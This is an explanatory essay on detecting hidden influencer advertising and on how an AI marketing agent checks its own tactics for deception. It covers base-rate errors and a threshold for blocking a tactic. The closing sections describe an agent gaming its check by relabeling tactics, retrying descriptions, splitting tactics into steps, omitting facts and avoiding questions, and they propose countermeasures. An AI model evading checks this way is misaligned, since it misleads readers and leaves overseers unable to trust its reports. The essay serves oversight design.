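Even experts don't always agree. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* that two experts agreed on 93% of posts by Dutch influencers, excluding the 10% of cases that were too uncertain to count. Their alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.74.

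Often a post doesn't show whether anyone paid for it. One influencer in the Dutch data shows a smoky eye look and tags several cosmetics brands. One of the brands may have paid her, or she may just be listing what she used. *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020) checked half of the posts that its software had flagged as hidden advertisements. It confirmed 81%, rejected 11%, and left the remaining 8% undecided.

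Researchers also define hidden advertising differently. Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues told the annotators in their main experiment to count free products as payment. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Chinese platform RedNote, counts only money. A reviewer who doesn't disclose that a knife was free would be an undisclosed advertiser under the first definition but apparently an ordinary user under the second.

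### Which cues help

Tagging another account is a strong clue, found in 94% of hidden advertisements in the Dutch data but only 13% of unpaid posts. On RedNote, the signs include purchase links, exaggerated sales language and a focus on a single brand. Sellers often put the clue in the comments, for example by inviting readers to message them privately. Zheng and colleagues' best model did significantly worse without comments or images. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used a model to search for spoken endorsements, discount codes and hashtags.

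Such cues can mislead models, and some that Gui and colleagues tested misclassified a tagged friend as an advertiser. An agent that relied on cues could make a worse mistake by treating the deletion of a brand's tag as a fix for a paid post, when the deletion would make the payment even harder for readers to spot.

Language models can find most hidden advertisements. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 found 89% of them, while BERT, an older model, found 11%. But the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to favor "sponsored" when unsure, and judging by its scores, about a third of its flags were wrong, even though half the posts were sponsored. The best model in the Dutch study scored 0.93 on F1, which combines how many advertisements a model finds with how many of its flags are correct. On 95 posts that had divided the experts or left them unsure, the best score was 0.80.

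Giving a model the full rules doesn't reliably help it find hidden advertisements. GPT-5 nano, a small model, found 87% of them when its instructions only named the Dutch advertising codes, but 76% when the instructions included the full text with explanations. People who rated the model's reasoning did find it more helpful when the model had the full text.

That could be a problem if a principal relies on the agent's explanation. In the 2023 study, the majority verdict of four people matched GPT-3.5's on 78.5% of posts when they worked alone, and on 87% when they could read its explanations. The difference was larger among legal experts, though the experts who read the explanations were not the same ones who worked alone. The explanations may have helped people judge the posts correctly, or may only have persuaded them to agree with GPT-3.5.

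### Organized campaigns

A check on one post at a time can easily miss a campaign. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (2017) points out that telling a campaign from a grassroots conversation is difficult in both theory and practice. Its software was 75% accurate early on and more than 95% accurate once a topic was trending. The content of posts was useful throughout, while their timing and the network of accounts became more useful as data accumulated. An agent has to decide before anyone posts, so it can't wait for that data as a platform can.

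Grimme's *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, November 2026) uses software to classify single messages as AI-generated or not, then looks for patterns across time, users and topics. Grimme tested the method by planting GPT-written messages in real streams of posts. The language model RoBERTa was the best at spotting individual messages, and combining the results revealed clear patterns in the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

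The election result is harder to verify, because real campaigns come without confirmed labels to check it against. Researchers often have to build their own test cases. Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues, in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, attribute this to platforms' strict limits on sharing data and propose assembling artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones.

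A coordinated, AI-written campaign also isn't necessarily deceptive. If 30 employees used a chatbot to write properly disclosed posts on launch day, such a detector might flag them even though they misled no one. It might also miss 50 founders who typed their own insincere praise.

### What the agent knows

An outside detector has to infer who paid for a post and who controls the account. The agent often has this information because it sent the gifts, wrote the replies or received the instructions. Gui and colleagues note that a post alone doesn't reveal everything the legal definition of advertising requires, such as the relationship between an advertiser and a third party. For the smoky eye look, a brand's payment records could settle the question.

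But the agent can't tell from those records what readers will infer or whether they will care. In *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-luna independently label 504 YouTube videos with sponsored segments. The models agreed on the type of offer in 94.4% of cases, but on the full set of legal concerns in only 44.4%. Matching several flags exactly is a demanding standard, but the models also often disagreed on individual concerns. GPT-5.4 found the disclosure inadequate in 98 videos where GPT-5.6-luna didn't, and GPT-5.6-luna found a misleading claim in 128 where GPT-5.4 didn't.

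When research teams gave their systems the linked sales page as extra evidence, the systems got better at identifying the product but hardly any better at identifying legal concerns. An agent is therefore likely to be better than an outside detector at establishing the facts, but perhaps not at predicting how readers will interpret them.

Existing tests of AI deception provide little evidence about that skill. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, such as invented facts, but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on true statements that mislead, and none focuses mainly on them. An agent that never invents a nurse could do well on most of these tests and still publish the employee's accurate backpack review without mentioning her job. Shi and colleagues suggest adding versions that test whether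 a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 tactics, of which 50 are deceptive, and its check correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It catches 45 of the 50 deceptive tactics but also flags 95 of the 950 fair ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. Most flags are wrong because there are 19 times as many fair tactics as deceptive ones.

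Outside detectors face the same difficulty. The table uses published scores to estimate how they would do if 5% of posts were hidden advertisements.

| Detector | Hidden ads caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Gui and colleagues) | 93% | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-4o (Zheng and colleagues) | 84% | 13% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on RedNote posts (Zheng and colleagues) | 73% | 3% | 58% |

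In the actual RedNote data, where 12.3% of posts were covert advertisements, 46% of GPT-4o's flags were correct. The trained Qwen model misses more advertisements, but its flags are more likely to be correct because it rarely flags ordinary users' posts. The reliability of the agent's flags also depends mostly on how rarely it flags fair tactics. Raising its accuracy on deceptive tactics to 99% would increase the share of correct flags only from 32% to 34%, while raising its accuracy on fair tactics to 99% instead would increase that share to 83%.

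An agent that refused every tactic it flagged would lose a tenth of the fair ones. It can avoid much of this loss by asking the principal about each flagged tactic, which means 140 questions instead of 1,000.

### When to block a tactic

If the agent can't get an answer, it has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the tactic is deceptive, C the cost of blocking a fair tactic, and H the harm of letting a deceptive one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the tactic is fair, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Letting the tactic through has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

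p > C/(C + H)

Suppose that blocking a fair post costs the budgeting app $200 in lost business, and a deceptive post does $1,800 of harm. The agent should then block a post if its chance of being deceptive is above 200/2,000, or 10%. A flagged tactic has a 32% chance of being deceptive, so the agent should block it, even though about two out of three flags are wrong. An unflagged tactic has only a five in 860 chance of being deceptive, or 0.6%, so it can go ahead.

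H has to include harm to readers and honest competitors. If the agent counted only the company's expected $50 in fines and refunds, the threshold would rise to 80%, and the agent would let every flagged tactic through.

Blocking a flagged tactic has an expected cost of about $136, which is 68% of $200. If asking a question would cost less than $136 and settle whether the tactic is deceptive, the agent should ask it.

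These results depend on a realistic estimate of p. Shi and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found language models to be overconfident. If an agent assigns a 5% probability of deception to tactics that are deceptive 20% of the time, it will wrongly allow them at a 10% threshold. The principal can check for this error by comparing the agent's past estimates with what later investigation found.

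### How the check fails under pressure to grow

The calculations so far assume that the agent is trying to reach the right verdict. An agent rewarded for sign-ups may come to favour whatever tactics bring them in, and it can get a deceptive tactic through the check without making the tactic any more honest.

An agent may get a deceptive tactic past the check by relabeling it. It could call a pod a "launch support circle" or an invented nurse a "composite customer story". Small differences in the description may affect the result more than they should. In the ChildSafeAds study, near-duplicate examples had the same full set of legal flags only 43–63% of the time. If a check catches a deceptive tactic 90% of the time and the agent tries five descriptions, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent.

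To prevent this, a second model can judge the facts without seeing the tactic's name or the growth target, and its first verdict can stand unless a fact changes. But the agent still supplies the facts, so if it writes that 50 founders will comment and leaves out that they promised to, the second model may approve the pod.

An agent can also split a tactic into steps that look harmless. For example, it might invite 50 founders to a group chat on Monday, share the app's launch post there on Wednesday, and on Friday thank everyone who commented and share the next founder's post. It never asks for a like, but by the second launch everyone knows one is expected. Covert advertisers on RedNote sometimes do something similar by putting the purchase link in the comments instead of the post. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 34 of their trained model's errors and found that in 12 of them the model had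 missed clues in the comments.

Checking the whole campaign would catch this if the agent checks again whenever the post or its comments change. Somebody still has to decide which steps belong together, which is difficult if a contractor carries out one of them months later. Treating everything the company does as one campaign would avoid that decision, but then one doubtful post could hold up dozens of honest ones.

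The easiest way to cheat is to avoid asking a question. Suppose the agent suspects that Maya the nurse doesn't exist, but her story is its best advertisement. It may have to drop the story if it asks the founder, so it could keep quiet and truthfully record that nobody told it she was invented.

A principal can remove this temptation by having the agent count a lack of confirmation against the tactic. Before publishing anything, the agent would have to name the fact that could reverse its verdict and say who confirmed it. This won't help if the founder lies or if the agent never thinks of that fact.

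Random audits can catch some of the deceptive tactics that the check misses, but they need to be large. A person who fully investigated 100 of the 860 tactics that passed would have only a 46% chance of finding at least one of the five deceptive ones. An auditor with limited time should start with the tactics that would do the most harm if they were deceptive, such as health claims aimed at parents.
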